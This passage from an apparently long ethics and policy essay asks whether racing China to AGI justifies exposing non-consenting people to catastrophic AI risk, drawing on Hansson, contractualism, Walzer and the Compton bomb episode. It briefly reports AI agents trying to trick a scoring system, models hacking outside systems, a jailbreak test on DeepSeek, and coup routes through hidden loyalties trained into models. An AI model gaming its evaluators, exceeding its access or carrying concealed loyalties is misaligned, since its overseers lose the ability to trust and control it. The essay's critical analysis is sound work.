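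Estimates of how much racing adds to the chance of catastrophe should subtract the accidents that racing prevents. In a passage from September that Bauschard quotes, Amodei warned that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". If racing adds five points of risk from American AI but removes two points from carelessly developed Chinese AI, the net increase is three points. Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers take less care. Anthropic cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The test shows a serious difference in protection against misuse, but it provides little evidence about who is more likely to lose control of a model.

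The formula leaves out the benefits of AI, which would also arrive sooner. Amodei recalls in his September essay that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. Such benefits are a real reason for speed, but they would be just as strong a reason if China had no AI industry, so they can't support the claim that democracies must hurry because of a rival. The formula also sets no upper limit on acceptable danger, whereas the physicist Arthur Compton said he had set one before the first atomic bomb test.

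### Whether AI could make a tyranny permanent

The first reason to set *k* high is that a tyranny might last a long time. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and that most people will be inhumane only up to a limit. In August 1991, for instance, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. A government that could watch everyone with AI and send armed drones wouldn't depend on such a unit. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that human officers couldn't manage alone.

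Amodei doesn't think a balance of power between countries would solve this. The world could split into several autocratic blocs, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Even if no bloc could conquer the others, each could still crush its own people, who would have no powerful AI to defend themselves.

However, soldiers refusing orders is only one way that tyrannies end. Mao Zedong's successors reversed much of his programme within a few years of his death in 1976, without a revolution. AI might protect a regime from its subjects, but the regime's leaders could still quarrel, die or change their minds. A regime that relied on AI instead of officials would also have to keep control of that AI indefinitely, which nobody yet knows how to do.

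*k* depends heavily on how long the tyranny lasts. Suppose humanity would otherwise have a thousand good years ahead, extinction would take all of them, and years under tyranny are worth nothing. If the regime has a 1% chance of falling each year, it will last about a century on average, and *k* is about 0.1. If the yearly chance is one in a thousand, the regime will take up more than half of the thousand years on average, and *k* is about 0.63. *k* reaches the 0.3 of the first example only if the yearly chance is below about a third of one per cent. The real numbers are unknown, but this is why Amodei's argument about human enforcers matters so much. If AI makes tyranny only as durable as the Soviet Union, which lasted about seventy years, the case for racing is much weaker.

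### World domination or repression at home

To do most of the harm that the companies describe, China would have to use its AI lead beyond its borders, and Amodei thinks it could. He compares a war between a country with powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice. Nuclear weapons might not protect the weaker side, because AI could help an attacker find that side's submarines, manipulate the people who run its arsenal, or blind the satellites that detect a launch. Drones and cyberdefences could protect the weaker side only if it had comparable AI to direct them. Each generation of AI also helps to build the next, so the leader's advantage might keep growing. Amodei therefore wants to be sure that no authoritarian country "gets to this loop first".

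Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that authoritarianism describes how a government treats its own people, while other countries need to know whether it is aggressive. The magazine considers the United States much more dangerous than China on that measure, citing Vietnam, the wars after 2001, the seizure of Venezuela's president and the threat to take Greenland. It argues that China has no comparable record. It also says Amodei neglects the security dilemma, in which each side's defensive preparations look like aggression to the other.

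The distinction is right, and Amodei gives too little evidence about what Beijing would do abroad to support his case. But a record of restraint is weaker evidence when a country has lacked the power to act otherwise. Beijing claims Taiwan, a democracy of 23 million people, and has never ruled out taking it by force. A government that expected to win easily might behave differently from one that expected a ruinous war. The United States is uncertain in the same way, because its allies have never seen how it would behave with no rival able to resist it.

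Bauschard calls the step from a Chinese lead to military domination an "incomplete link chain" because a better model doesn't mine minerals, build drones or move an army. He also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI in general may escape human control while assuming, when he writes about China, that the same systems will obey the Communist Party.

Amodei has a partial answer, since he warned in September that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI and that, if they didn't, they could dominate democracies. But Bauschard's point still matters. If AGI is very hard to control, a Chinese project is more likely to end in catastrophe than in Chinese dominance, and a hurried American project is likely to end the same way. If AGI is easy to control, racing adds little danger, and a Chinese government could use its AI as it liked. The case for racing is therefore strongest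 for people who think control is fairly easy. Amodei's position requires control to be hard enough to justify slowing down but easy enough for a hurried Chinese project to succeed. That is possible, but the range is narrower than either warning alone suggests.

An American lead might do little to prevent repression inside China. The Communist Party doesn't need the world's best AI to watch Chinese citizens, only AI that is good enough, and a country nine months behind will have that nine months later. Amodei's own picture of rival autocratic blocs implies that repression could continue despite a democratic lead. He hopes that a dominant coalition of democracies could "contain" autocracies and limit their abuses, and strict chip controls might reduce how many people a regime could monitor. But those benefits would come from containment and chip controls, so it would be a mistake to count them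 in favor of faster American development, which wouldn't end the repression.

People who speak of a Chinese lead usually combine these outcomes, so *k* has to be an average. Suppose such a lead would end in world domination one time in five, with a harm of 0.8. Otherwise it would add repression mostly within China and its client states, with a harm of 0.1. The average is 0.24, just short of the 0.3 needed to justify racing in the first example. If domination followed two times in five, the average would be 0.38, which is enough. Intelligence about how Beijing would use a lead can therefore matter as much as intelligence about how soon it might get one.

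### Whether extinction is different in kind

The value of *k* depends on what counts as an AI catastrophe. If it means an accident that kills ten million people and teaches governments to be careful, a lasting world tyranny would probably be much worse, and *k* could be far above 1. If it means extinction, the comparison changes, because nobody would be left to recover. The formula requires the same definition throughout, so it would be a mistake to count every large accident when estimating the added risk and then choose *k* as if each one killed everybody.

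Extinction and permanent tyranny seem closest in badness to someone who cares mainly about future generations, since either could destroy nearly all the good those generations would have enjoyed. The gap is bigger for someone who cares mainly about people alive today. On this view, it hardly matters whether a tyranny lasts one century or ten, and *k* depends on whether living under it would be worse than being killed. Most people under today's dictatorships clearly want to go on living, so someone with this view would have to expect an AI tyranny to be far crueller than those to put *k* above 1.

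In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought compares an AI that seizes the world with a person or small group that uses AI to seize it. He leans towards thinking the AI would be less bad. Developers reward models for being honest and kind, whereas evolution often favored selfishness in humans. A person willing to take over the world is also likely to be unusually ruthless, and might be vengeful or sadistic. An AI that took over would have failed to learn obedience, but Davidson thinks it might still have learned decent values.

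He concedes that future models will spend much more of their training on automated tasks that reward success, which could leave them with goals that are worthless to humans. The Hugging Face agents tried to trick a scoring system, which makes that concession more significant.

Readers raised further objections when Davidson posted *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong. One argued that neural networks often learn goals quite different from those their trainers intended, and that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to kill everyone. Few people want humanity to die out, this reader argued, because most of what people want, even when it is cruel, involves other people. A human tyranny would also leave "an ongoing possibility of change", which extinction would end. Another reader replied that a ruler with absolute power might prefer AI companions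 and see no need to keep other humans alive.

The objectors have the better argument about extinction, because survival keeps open possibilities that nobody can foresee. Davidson's argument still shows that *k* isn't obviously below 1. But it does little to support the democracies-first justification, because he worries about anyone who takes over, including an American president or the head of an American company. He also has a small group in mind, and the Chinese Communist Party has roughly 100 million members, although a leader with obedient AI might no longer need the party.

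### If the winner abuses its power

The companies usually leave out a third outcome, in which a democracy wins and its government, or the company that built the AI, uses it to take power permanently. Amodei does take this seriously. Mowshowitz reports in *On the Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei most fears the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other autocracies, and then AI companies. Mowshowitz finds it "curious" that the companies come last.

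Including this outcome can reverse the result. Suppose racing also raises the chance of such an abuse from 2% to 5%, and that the abuse would be as bad as authoritarian dominance. In the first example, the total chance of domination by anyone now falls by seven points instead of ten, so *k* must exceed about 0.43 to justify racing. In the second, where racing cuts the chance of authoritarian dominance by only two points, the total chance of domination rises by one point. No value of *k* can justify racing in that case, because racing makes both catastrophe and domination more likely.

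Abuses by the democracies we know are easier to reverse than those of authoritarian states, and should count for less, because these democracies have courts, elections and officials who can refuse orders. But Amodei's argument about enforcers applies to democracies too. Mowshowitz thinks AI may remove the conditions under which democracy has worked, since a state that doesn't need its citizens as workers, soldiers or officials has less reason to listen to them.

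Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes three main ways a small group might seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI that obeys only him. Someone inside a company could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later adopts. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to AI much stronger than anyone else's, and use it to plan a coup, break into computers or design weapons. A wide national lead makes this last route easier unless several institutions share access to the best models. Racing also leaves legislators less time to forbid AI that obeys only the head of state, and auditors less time to look for hidden loyalties.

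In the online discussion of that research, one commenter pointed out that a coup could also help a misaligned AI take over. The plotters would have to trust their AI to use force, and they couldn't easily rely on the people they were pushing aside to supervise it. The risks of tyranny and loss of control therefore overlap, and a precaution against one may reduce both.

The computer scientist David Duvenaud told the 80,000 Hours podcast that societies could drift towards outcomes no one wants, such as growth for its own sake, even if every AI followed its owner's goals. Winning a race with China wouldn't prevent that drift.

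Amodei's main safeguard is to rule out uses of AI that "would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", above all mass surveillance and propaganda at home. He argues that existing American law may not be enough, because the government could probably record every conversation on the street without violating the constitution. Until now nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out who was loyal. He would support new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment.

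Amodei is less strict about autonomous weapons and AI that advises on strategy, because democracies may need them for defence. His main fear is that there will be "too small a number of 'fingers on the button'", allowing a handful of people to use a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. By June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he also wanted to ban the use of autonomous weapons domestically and close the loophole that lets agencies buy personal data from brokers.

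Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his warning that companies like his own could use their products to "brainwash their massive consumer user base". He doubts that ordinary corporate governance can control these companies, and suggests that they publicly commit not to build private stocks of weapons, let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability, or turn their products into propaganda. These limits are sensible, but voluntary promises are weak protection against abuse by the companies that make them.

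Anthropic has already tested how a democratic government responds to such limits. In the *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* with the Pentagon, he affirmed the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies, and wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. When Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation. American courts can evidently still rule against the government in such a dispute,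 but the two sides should have agreed on the limits before the government had the models.

The Decoder adds that Anthropic supplies Claude to agencies through Palantir, a data company whose software helps American immigration officers track down migrants. The Decoder doesn't consider this a breach of Amodei's rules, but it warns that his products could strengthen autocracy at home.

### Comparisons that make racing look better than it is

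Defenders of racing often compare it with surrender. In January Amodei wrote that if all companies in democracies "stopped or slowed", authoritarian countries would keep going, as if the two had the same effect. By September he was proposing to slow down within the limits of the American lead. An invented example shows why the difference matters. It uses the earlier figures for racing and a slower pace, adds a complete stop, and sets *k* at 0.2.

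| Choice | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of authoritarian dominance | Expected harm, on a scale where certain catastrophe is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop completely | 4% | 40% | 12 |
| Slower pace | 7% | 15% | 10 |
| Race | 10% | 5% | 11 |

Building AI more slowly is better than either racing or stopping. Continuing to build at all provides most of the protection against authoritarian dominance, while racing adds only a little more and considerably raises the risk of losing control of AI. Racing is still better than stopping, so someone who considers only those two options will race. A company that says it can't stop because of China may be right, but that isn't a reason to go at full speed.

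A company can also wrongly credit its own decision to race with the benefit to the whole country. The ten-point reduction in the example is what the United States gains if all its developers race. If one of five roughly equal companies goes slower, the other four still hold the lead, so its racing may reduce the chance of authoritarian dominance by only a tenth of a point. Suppose its racing also adds a fifth of the extra catastrophic risk, or 0.6 of a point. Then *k* must exceed 6 to justify it. The benefit shrinks more than the danger because any one of the five can keep the country ahead, but a single careless company can still cause a catastrophe.

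The company could answer that it is far ahead of its domestic rivals, or that its example makes them safer. Either could be true and would change the numbers. But the claim that its example makes rivals safer repeats the careful-company justification, and the company would have to defend it with evidence about other American developers rather than about China.

Finally, the estimates often come from people who gain if the answer is to race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a similar objection to Amodei's call to slow down: even if his concern is genuine, his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, with talk of a $30 trillion market. The objection applies with more force to a company that argues for speed. If its staff put the added risk at three points and the reduction in authoritarian dominance at ten, while a sceptic puts them at five and four,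 the required *k* is 0.3 by the staff's figures and 1.25 by the sceptic's. The staff needn't be lying, since honest people could disagree by that much about events that have never happened.

A director or legislator can ask the company to state all its estimates, then replace each with the one least favourable to racing that an informed outsider would defend. If the calculation still favours racing, the case for it is strong. Such an outsider is hard to find, because the calculation requires knowledge of both AI safety and Beijing's plans. Evaluators inside the companies can judge how much danger a shorter safety programme adds, but they know little about Beijing's plans. Intelligence agencies know more about Beijing, but they depend heavily on the companies to learn what the newest models can do.

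## Whether a good cause permits a company to endanger people who have not agreed

Suppose an informed outsider checks a company's estimates and racing is still expected to prevent more harm than it adds. That total doesn't show who bears the danger and who gets the protection. An AI catastrophe could kill anyone on Earth, and most people live outside both the United States, which has about one in 25 of the world's people, and China, which has about one in six. Most people will never own shares in a frontier developer, and hardly any have agreed to the risk.

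Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, uses a gas leak in a chemical factory to show that comparing expected deaths can leave out fairness. The managers can send in the only person able to repair the leak, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas outside, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one in a thousand chance of dying. Releasing the gas would kill about ten people on average and sending the repairman about one, so a manager who counts only expected deaths would send him in. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to, because it may be unfair to make one person bear so much of the risk.

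Expected totals are a better guide when similar decisions come up often. A road-safety rule that minimises expected deaths will almost certainly save lives, because luck averages out over thousands of accidents. As Hansson points out, luck can't average out over a nuclear war, and the same is true of losing control of AGI.

Nobody can have an absolute right to be free of risk from others. Driving through a town slightly endangers everyone in it, and if each resident had a veto, nobody could drive. Hansson therefore starts from a right not to be put at risk, which good enough reasons can override. After rejecting several simpler rules, he proposes that we may expose a person to a risk only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

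Driving can meet that condition, because people who endanger each other on the road also get to use it. The race to AGI meets it much less well. American developers endanger a farmer in Bolivia who poses no similar danger to them. Under Amodei's entente, her country would share in the benefits if it supported the coalition's strategy, but she would be in danger either way.

### Prospects beforehand or harm afterwards

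Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, judge an action by whether anyone could reasonably reject the principles that permit it. They compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up, so many small benefits can't outweigh one person's terrible loss. But contractualists disagree about how to measure a complaint when an action is risky.

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends judging a risk *ex ante*, by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. In one example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a permanent limp. The other would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. The second vaccine offers every child better prospects, so no child has a complaint against it beforehand. But about a thousand children would die,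 and someone who judges *ex post*, by the harm that results, will say that each of them has a stronger complaint than a child the first vaccine left with a limp.

James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes the resulting dilemma. Judging by actual harm makes most public policy hard to justify, because almost any large project kills somebody, but judging by prospects can turn into the cost-benefit analysis that contractualists wanted to avoid. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risks they have to live under.

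To see what judging by prospects implies for AI, suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that racing adds three percentage points to everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. Suppose it also makes some people less likely to fall under authoritarian rule, and that living under such rule is half as bad as death.

| Person | Added chance of death | Reduced chance of falling under authoritarian rule | Net change in prospects |
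|---|---|---|---|
| A voter in Taiwan | 3 points | 15 points | 4.5 better |
| A voter in the United States | 3 points | 10 points | 2 better |
| A voter in Brazil | 3 points | 4 points | 1 worse |
| A citizen of China | 3 points | None | 3 worse |

These four people gain on average, but two of them lose, so racing fails Hansson's test. Frick's approach can give a different answer. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* explains that on such a view we should satisfy the strongest individual claim, which here belongs to the Taiwanese voter and favours racing. If racing protected her only as much as it protects the American, the strongest claim would be the Chinese citizen's and racing would be wrong. A company that relies on this reasoning must therefore show that racing protects the people most exposed to Beijing.

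The choice between the two methods matters less for human extinction than for vaccines. The second vaccine is almost certain to kill someone, though each child's risk is tiny. But if an AI catastrophe would kill everybody, each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that the catastrophe happens. Discounting the resulting harms by their probability therefore gives much the same answer as looking at each person's prospects.

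*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why society owes compensation to victims of useful but risky activities, though most people think society does owe it. The promise of compensation helps to make ordinary risks fair, but nobody can compensate the victims of extinction, so a developer would have to make the arrangement fair in advance.

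### A greater evil

A company with a geopolitical mission can reply that it is preventing something much worse than the danger it creates. Firefighters may demolish a house to stop a fire from destroying the whole street, even if the owner has done nothing wrong and hasn't agreed. Developers might claim a similar permission if the alternative is a lasting world tyranny.

But few people think a slightly better total is enough. Hardly anyone would let a surgeon kill one patient and use the organs to save two others. Most philosophers who accept that we may harm innocent people to prevent a greater evil require the evil to be much greater, though they disagree about how much. In the earlier example, racing broke even when authoritarian dominance was 30% as bad as the catastrophe. If the evil prevented must be five times as great as the harm, dominance would have to be 1.5 times as bad as the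 catastrophe.

The developers also have a weaker justification than the firefighters, who usually demolish a house that the fire would have reached anyway. A developer adds a new danger, and many of the people it endangers might never have been harmed by China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish between whether racing serves a country's interests and whether it is morally right. They note that the moral case requires the country's victory to be much better for the world, not just better for the country itself.

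### Defending others

Defending someone from attack can justify more harm than preventing a greater evil can. A defender may kill the attacker, and if necessary several attackers, without having to show that the overall outcome is better. On this view, AI companies resemble the factories that built fighter aircraft for Britain in 1940. The comparison is strongest for the defence of Taiwan, because Beijing claims the island.

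But the wider permission covers only harm to the attackers. The Bolivian farmer isn't attacking anyone, and neither are most people in China. Defenders may sometimes endanger bystanders, but only under conditions like those for a just war. One of these, legitimate authority, is about who may decide, while the others are about the danger and the response to it.

There must be a real threat. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer allows a state to strike first only if an enemy clearly intends to harm it, is actively preparing to do so, and waiting would greatly increase the danger. China's conduct doesn't meet that standard, since the evidence doesn't show its government racing to build AGI. Developers can answer that they are arming, not striking, and that countries may arm against threats that are only possible. Countries normally may, because a new fighter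 aircraft does little harm until someone uses it. But developing AGI is more like running a factory that might destroy neighbouring countries by accident, and justifying that would take much better evidence of a threat.

Racing must also be necessary, which it isn't if something less dangerous would protect people well enough. Chip controls, better security against theft and a slower pace within the present lead could all protect democracies without adding as much risk. A company would have to show that these had failed or were bound to fail. War, similarly, must be a last resort, so governments have to try reasonable alternatives first, though not hopeless ones. Trump's response to Amodei suggests that his administration hasn't seriously explored one reasonable alternative to racing, a joint slowdown with China.

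Finally, the harm must be proportionate to what the defence achieves, and harm to people in the rival country counts too. Walzer adds that soldiers should accept some extra risk to spare civilians. The equivalent for a company is to give up revenue or market position to protect outsiders, and Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example. A company that exposes outsiders to the danger and keeps the profits from moving fast can't claim to meet this condition.

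#### Whether a Chinese lead would be a supreme emergency

Walzer thinks a political community may break even the rule against deliberately killing civilians, but only in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. The danger must be close and of an extraordinary kind, such as enslavement or massacre. Walzer thought Britain might have met both conditions when it stood almost alone against Nazi Germany and had few weapons except bombers. He thought the excuse ended once there were other ways to defeat Germany, but the Allies kept bombing German cities until 1945.

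A permanent AI tyranny could be terrible enough to count as a supreme emergency, but the danger isn't imminent in Walzer's sense. China is still behind, and nobody knows whether it would use a lead to conquer other countries. The best reply is that if AGI gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, democracies must act before the danger is imminent, because by then it may be too late.

This reply is strong because the closeness of a danger matters mainly as a sign that other options have run out. But it works only if there are no other options, and at present there are several. It also overlooks that a developer that loses control of AGI may destroy the people it wanted to save, whereas British bombers could not have destroyed Britain.

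### What the protected would agree to

Surgeons operate on unconscious accident victims because the patients would almost certainly agree if they could. A company might say the same of the people it protects. Many Taiwanese voters would probably accept some risk from American AI to avoid Beijing's control, and so might anyone who fears living under a permanent dictatorship.

But the surgeon can't ask the patient and has a good idea of what the patient wants, whereas an AI company can ask people and doesn't have a good idea of what they want. Hansson points out that no single rule for choosing when the odds are unknown would win everyone's agreement. A cautious person may be willing to give up almost anything to avoid extinction, while another will risk it to stay free. The Brazilian and the Chinese citizen in the example would be worse off under the bargain, so the company can't assume they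 consent just because the American would. Developers' employees have a real choice about whether to take the risk, and the company pays them for taking it. Hansson sees a moral difference between risking one's own life to earn a fortune and risking somebody else's.

If people were asked to accept the danger, they could also bargain. A Brazilian might accept it in return for a guaranteed share of the benefits, outside inspections and a limit on how fast developers move. Agreeing to those terms wouldn't mean she agreed to what the companies are doing now.

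### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The last argument does not depend on the company having good motives. If other developers will create the danger anyway, one more company may make nobody worse off. Glover (1975) examined the same argument in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, where it is made by a scientist offered a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks the research shouldn't happen but knows that an equally good candidate will take the job otherwise.

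Glover saw that this reasoning excuses too much. It would excuse a hired killer, because somebody else would always be willing to do the job. But he couldn't dismiss it on that ground, because he judged actions mainly by their consequences. He accepted that an action with no bad effects isn't wrong, and set out to show that such actions are rare.

One of Glover's replies concerns harms too small to notice. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating, and each bandit steals one villager's lunch. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from each villager's bowl of 100 beans. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but all the villagers go hungry again. Glover concluded that when harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a share of it. The same reasoning applies to a developer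 that shortens everyone's time for safety work by a few days. If ten companies do this, they take away weeks, and each is responsible for part of that loss.

Glover's other replies concern side effects. The scientist could do useful research instead, and by refusing could make chemical weapons less respectable among colleagues. Someone who takes the job can still campaign against such weapons, but people will suspect hypocrisy. Anthropic has that problem when it warns against self-improving AI while building it. Years of pretending may also corrupt a scientist who takes the job intending to work slowly. Glover paid particular attention to what he called spirals, in which one person's choice makes others more likely to do the same. When people sell a currency, its price falls and more of them sell. Glover wrote that refusals can "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". A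 new AI company can start a spiral if its rivals respond by moving faster, and one that slows down may start a spiral in the other direction.

None of this proves that the scientist must refuse. Glover imagined a scientist with little influence, a large family and no other job, for whom the side effects might favour accepting. He also rejected the question "what if everyone did that?", because a country in a nuclear stand-off might be destroyed if it did what it wished every country would do and disarmed. He was suspicious of people who avoid taking part in wrongdoing when others are harmed as a result. It would be self-indulgent for a careful researcher to leave a company without considering that a careless one may replace them.

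Frontier developers are much harder to replace than Glover's scientist, though, because there are so few of them. Their mission also depends on their being hard to replace. A company that claims its work will decide whether democracies win can't also say that this work makes no difference to the danger, unless the work changes who leads without changing how fast or how carefully the whole field moves.

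The argument that other developers would create the danger anyway excuses, at most, the danger that would exist without the company. If the chance of catastrophe would be 7% if a company did not race and 10% if it did, other developers' conduct does not excuse the extra three percentage points. The company might reply that if it held back, its rivals would take its place and bring the risk back to 10%. It would then need evidence that they could do so and that they wouldn't slow down if it slowed down.

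### The bomb and the atmosphere

In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer went to see Arthur Compton, who directed much of the early American research on the atomic bomb. According to Nautilus, citing Compton's later account, Oppenheimer's group had realised that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to start a fusion reaction in the oceans' hydrogen or the air's nitrogen, which could spread and burn up the planet. In 1959 Compton told the writer Pearl Buck that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

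According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the bomb project if the chance that an atomic explosion would destroy the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure turned out slightly lower. Few people have had a better geopolitical reason to take risks, since Germany had conquered much of Europe and was studying nuclear weapons itself. If giving up the bomb would have raised the chance of Nazi domination by ten percentage points, then on expected harm alone, Compton's limit makes sense only if he thought human extinction was more than 30,000 times as bad as Nazi rule. It seems more likely that he was setting a limit on what anyone may do to the rest of humanity, whatever the cause.

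The three-in-a-million figure is doubtful. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, and in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* he writes only that Compton "allegedly" gave it. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, denied there had ever been a three-in-a-million probability. Bethe told Horgan that the idea of the test igniting the atmosphere had never occurred to him, but soon after the war Time quoted him telling senators only that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". Buck's article is therefore better evidence of Compton's attitude than of any calculation.

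A calculation survives in LA-602, a 1946 Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that hot air would lose as radiation. Wherever they were unsure, they chose the assumption that made the danger greatest. The losses still exceeded the gains, although the margin fell to a factor of about 1.6 at temperatures that would require far larger bombs than anyone was then considering. They concluded that the reaction was unlikely to spread but recommended more work, because the argument was complex and the experimental evidence was thin.

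An AI developer could copy the physicists' habit of assuming the worst, but not yet their calculation. The physicists understood the forces between nuclei well, and nobody has comparable equations for whether an AI system will obey people. Tegmark has proposed that developers calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) reproduces a news report in which he puts the danger at 90%. Such a figure mostly reflects the assumptions of whoever calculates it, but publishing those assumptions would let others challenge them. Even a very rough figure would be useful, because an added risk of three percentage points is 10,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton.

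#### After Germany was out of the race

Germany, the rival that had justified starting the American bomb project, surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first atomic test in New Mexico. By then the physicists had satisfied themselves that the explosion wouldn't ignite the air. Germany had never been close to building a bomb, and Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, writes that its programme seems not even to have considered using fast neutrons, which a uranium bomb needs. He also mentions that the Americans' strict timetable required them to finish the bombs before the war was over.

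Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the bomb project at Los Alamos in 1944 because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using one. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled learning late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its attempt. He left that December, and few of his colleagues thought of doing the same. He remembered some saying they were curious to see whether the theory was right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or worried about their careers.

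Saving lives in the war with Japan was a serious reason to continue, but it wasn't why many of the scientists had joined. It needed a new debate, because Japan was a different enemy and had no bomb project close to success. Some of the scientists who stayed tried to have that debate. In the Franck Report of June 1945, a group in Chicago opposed using the bomb on Japan without warning. According to CERN Courier, Compton and Oppenheimer were among those who advised immediate military use.

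The comparison with AI has limits. Ord warns that AI isn't being developed on the brink of total war, that it isn't simply a weapon, and that companies may play a larger part than governments. Those differences make the case for taking extreme risks weaker than Compton's. They also make AI development harder to stop, because a company would still have customers, investors and a technology it wanted to finish even if its mission ended.

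### The precedent of nuclear deterrence

Defenders of the companies can answer that states have never kept to Compton's limit. For decades nuclear powers have exposed the whole world to the risk of nuclear war to deter each other. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Weapons tests also endangered outsiders. A 1954 account republished by the Future of Life Institute describes an American hydrogen bomb that exploded with the force of about 14 million tons of TNT instead of the expected four to six million. Several hundred people suffered radiation poisoning. Defenders can argue that if governments may take such risks to restrain a dangerous rival, AI companies in democracies may take comparable ones.

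The precedent of nuclear deterrence shows that many people accept some risk to outsiders when the alternative is to leave a rival with overwhelming power. But the outsiders never clearly accepted that risk, and in 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Walzer defended deterrence only reluctantly, as a response to a supreme emergency that had become permanent, and thought governments were obliged to look for a way out of it.

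Racing to AGI also differs from nuclear deterrence because the developer creates much of the danger by building and running the system, even if the rival never attacks. A government that keeps nuclear weapons hopes never to use them, and it can lower the risk of an accident while keeping the deterrent. The precedent would better support a plan to keep AI ready as a deterrent under strict control than a rush to build something nobody yet knows how to control.

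### A ceiling and an end date

A threat as serious as permanent tyranny can justify imposing some extra danger on people who haven't agreed, because a right not to be put at risk isn't absolute. But that danger must have a limit, and one way to set it is to start with the people who gain least. In the example, racing gives the Brazilian voter protection worth two points, so she has reason to accept up to two points of added catastrophic risk. The Chinese citizen gains nothing, so she has no reason to accept any added risk unless she gets something in return.

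Companies can therefore justify imposing more risk by doing more for the people they endanger. They could share medical and economic benefits with people whose governments don't support the entente, or spend some of their profits on protecting outsiders from misuse. This wouldn't make every risk acceptable, and some people will want a separate limit on the risk of extinction, as Compton apparently did, however large the benefits would be if humanity survived. No developer could show today that its AI meets a limit of three in a million. Someone who finds that limit impossibly strict still has to propose another, and to do so before knowing how much risk the company wants to take.

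The permission should also expire, and a developer could state in advance what would end it, such as China accepting inspections of its data centres or chip controls extending the American lead enough to finish the safety work. Rotblat could leave the project without deciding that joining it had been a mistake. An employee or director can likewise accept the original reason for hurrying and still ask every few months whether it holds.

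## Who is entitled to decide that the risk is worth taking

A limit on the danger is useful only if somebody sets it and the people exposed to it have reason to accept that decision. At present each company decides for itself. In November Amodei rejected a pause and chose how long Anthropic would delay training its next model. Those may have been good decisions, but Anthropic's leaders were also making them for people who had no say.

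Being right about China wouldn't give a company the authority to take this risk. A surgeon who is right that an operation will help still needs the patient's consent. Nobody can get separate consent from eight billion people, so a closer comparison is a general, who needs a government's order to go to war even when the general is right that the war is necessary.

### Five claims to authority

| Who would decide | Claim to authority | Conflict of interest | Practical limits |
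|---|---|---|---|
| Executives and boards | They know the models best and can stop work at once | They gain money and influence by continuing | They can't bind their rivals and know little about Beijing's plans |
| Investors | They own the company | Their gains have no ceiling, but they can lose only what they put in | Founders control the votes at some companies |
| The US government | Voters elected it, and it can bind every American company | It wants AI for its armed forces and economy | Congress is slow and learns much of what it knows from the companies |
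| Voters in democracies | Elected governments get their authority from them | They may accept danger to foreigners in return for their own protection | Most of them can't vote in the country where the companies are |
| Everyone endangered | They would bear the loss | Some would gain if America fell behind | No institution can ask them all, and many live under governments that don't let them answer freely |

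Executives know more about their models than anyone else, but they don't always act on what their staff tell them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

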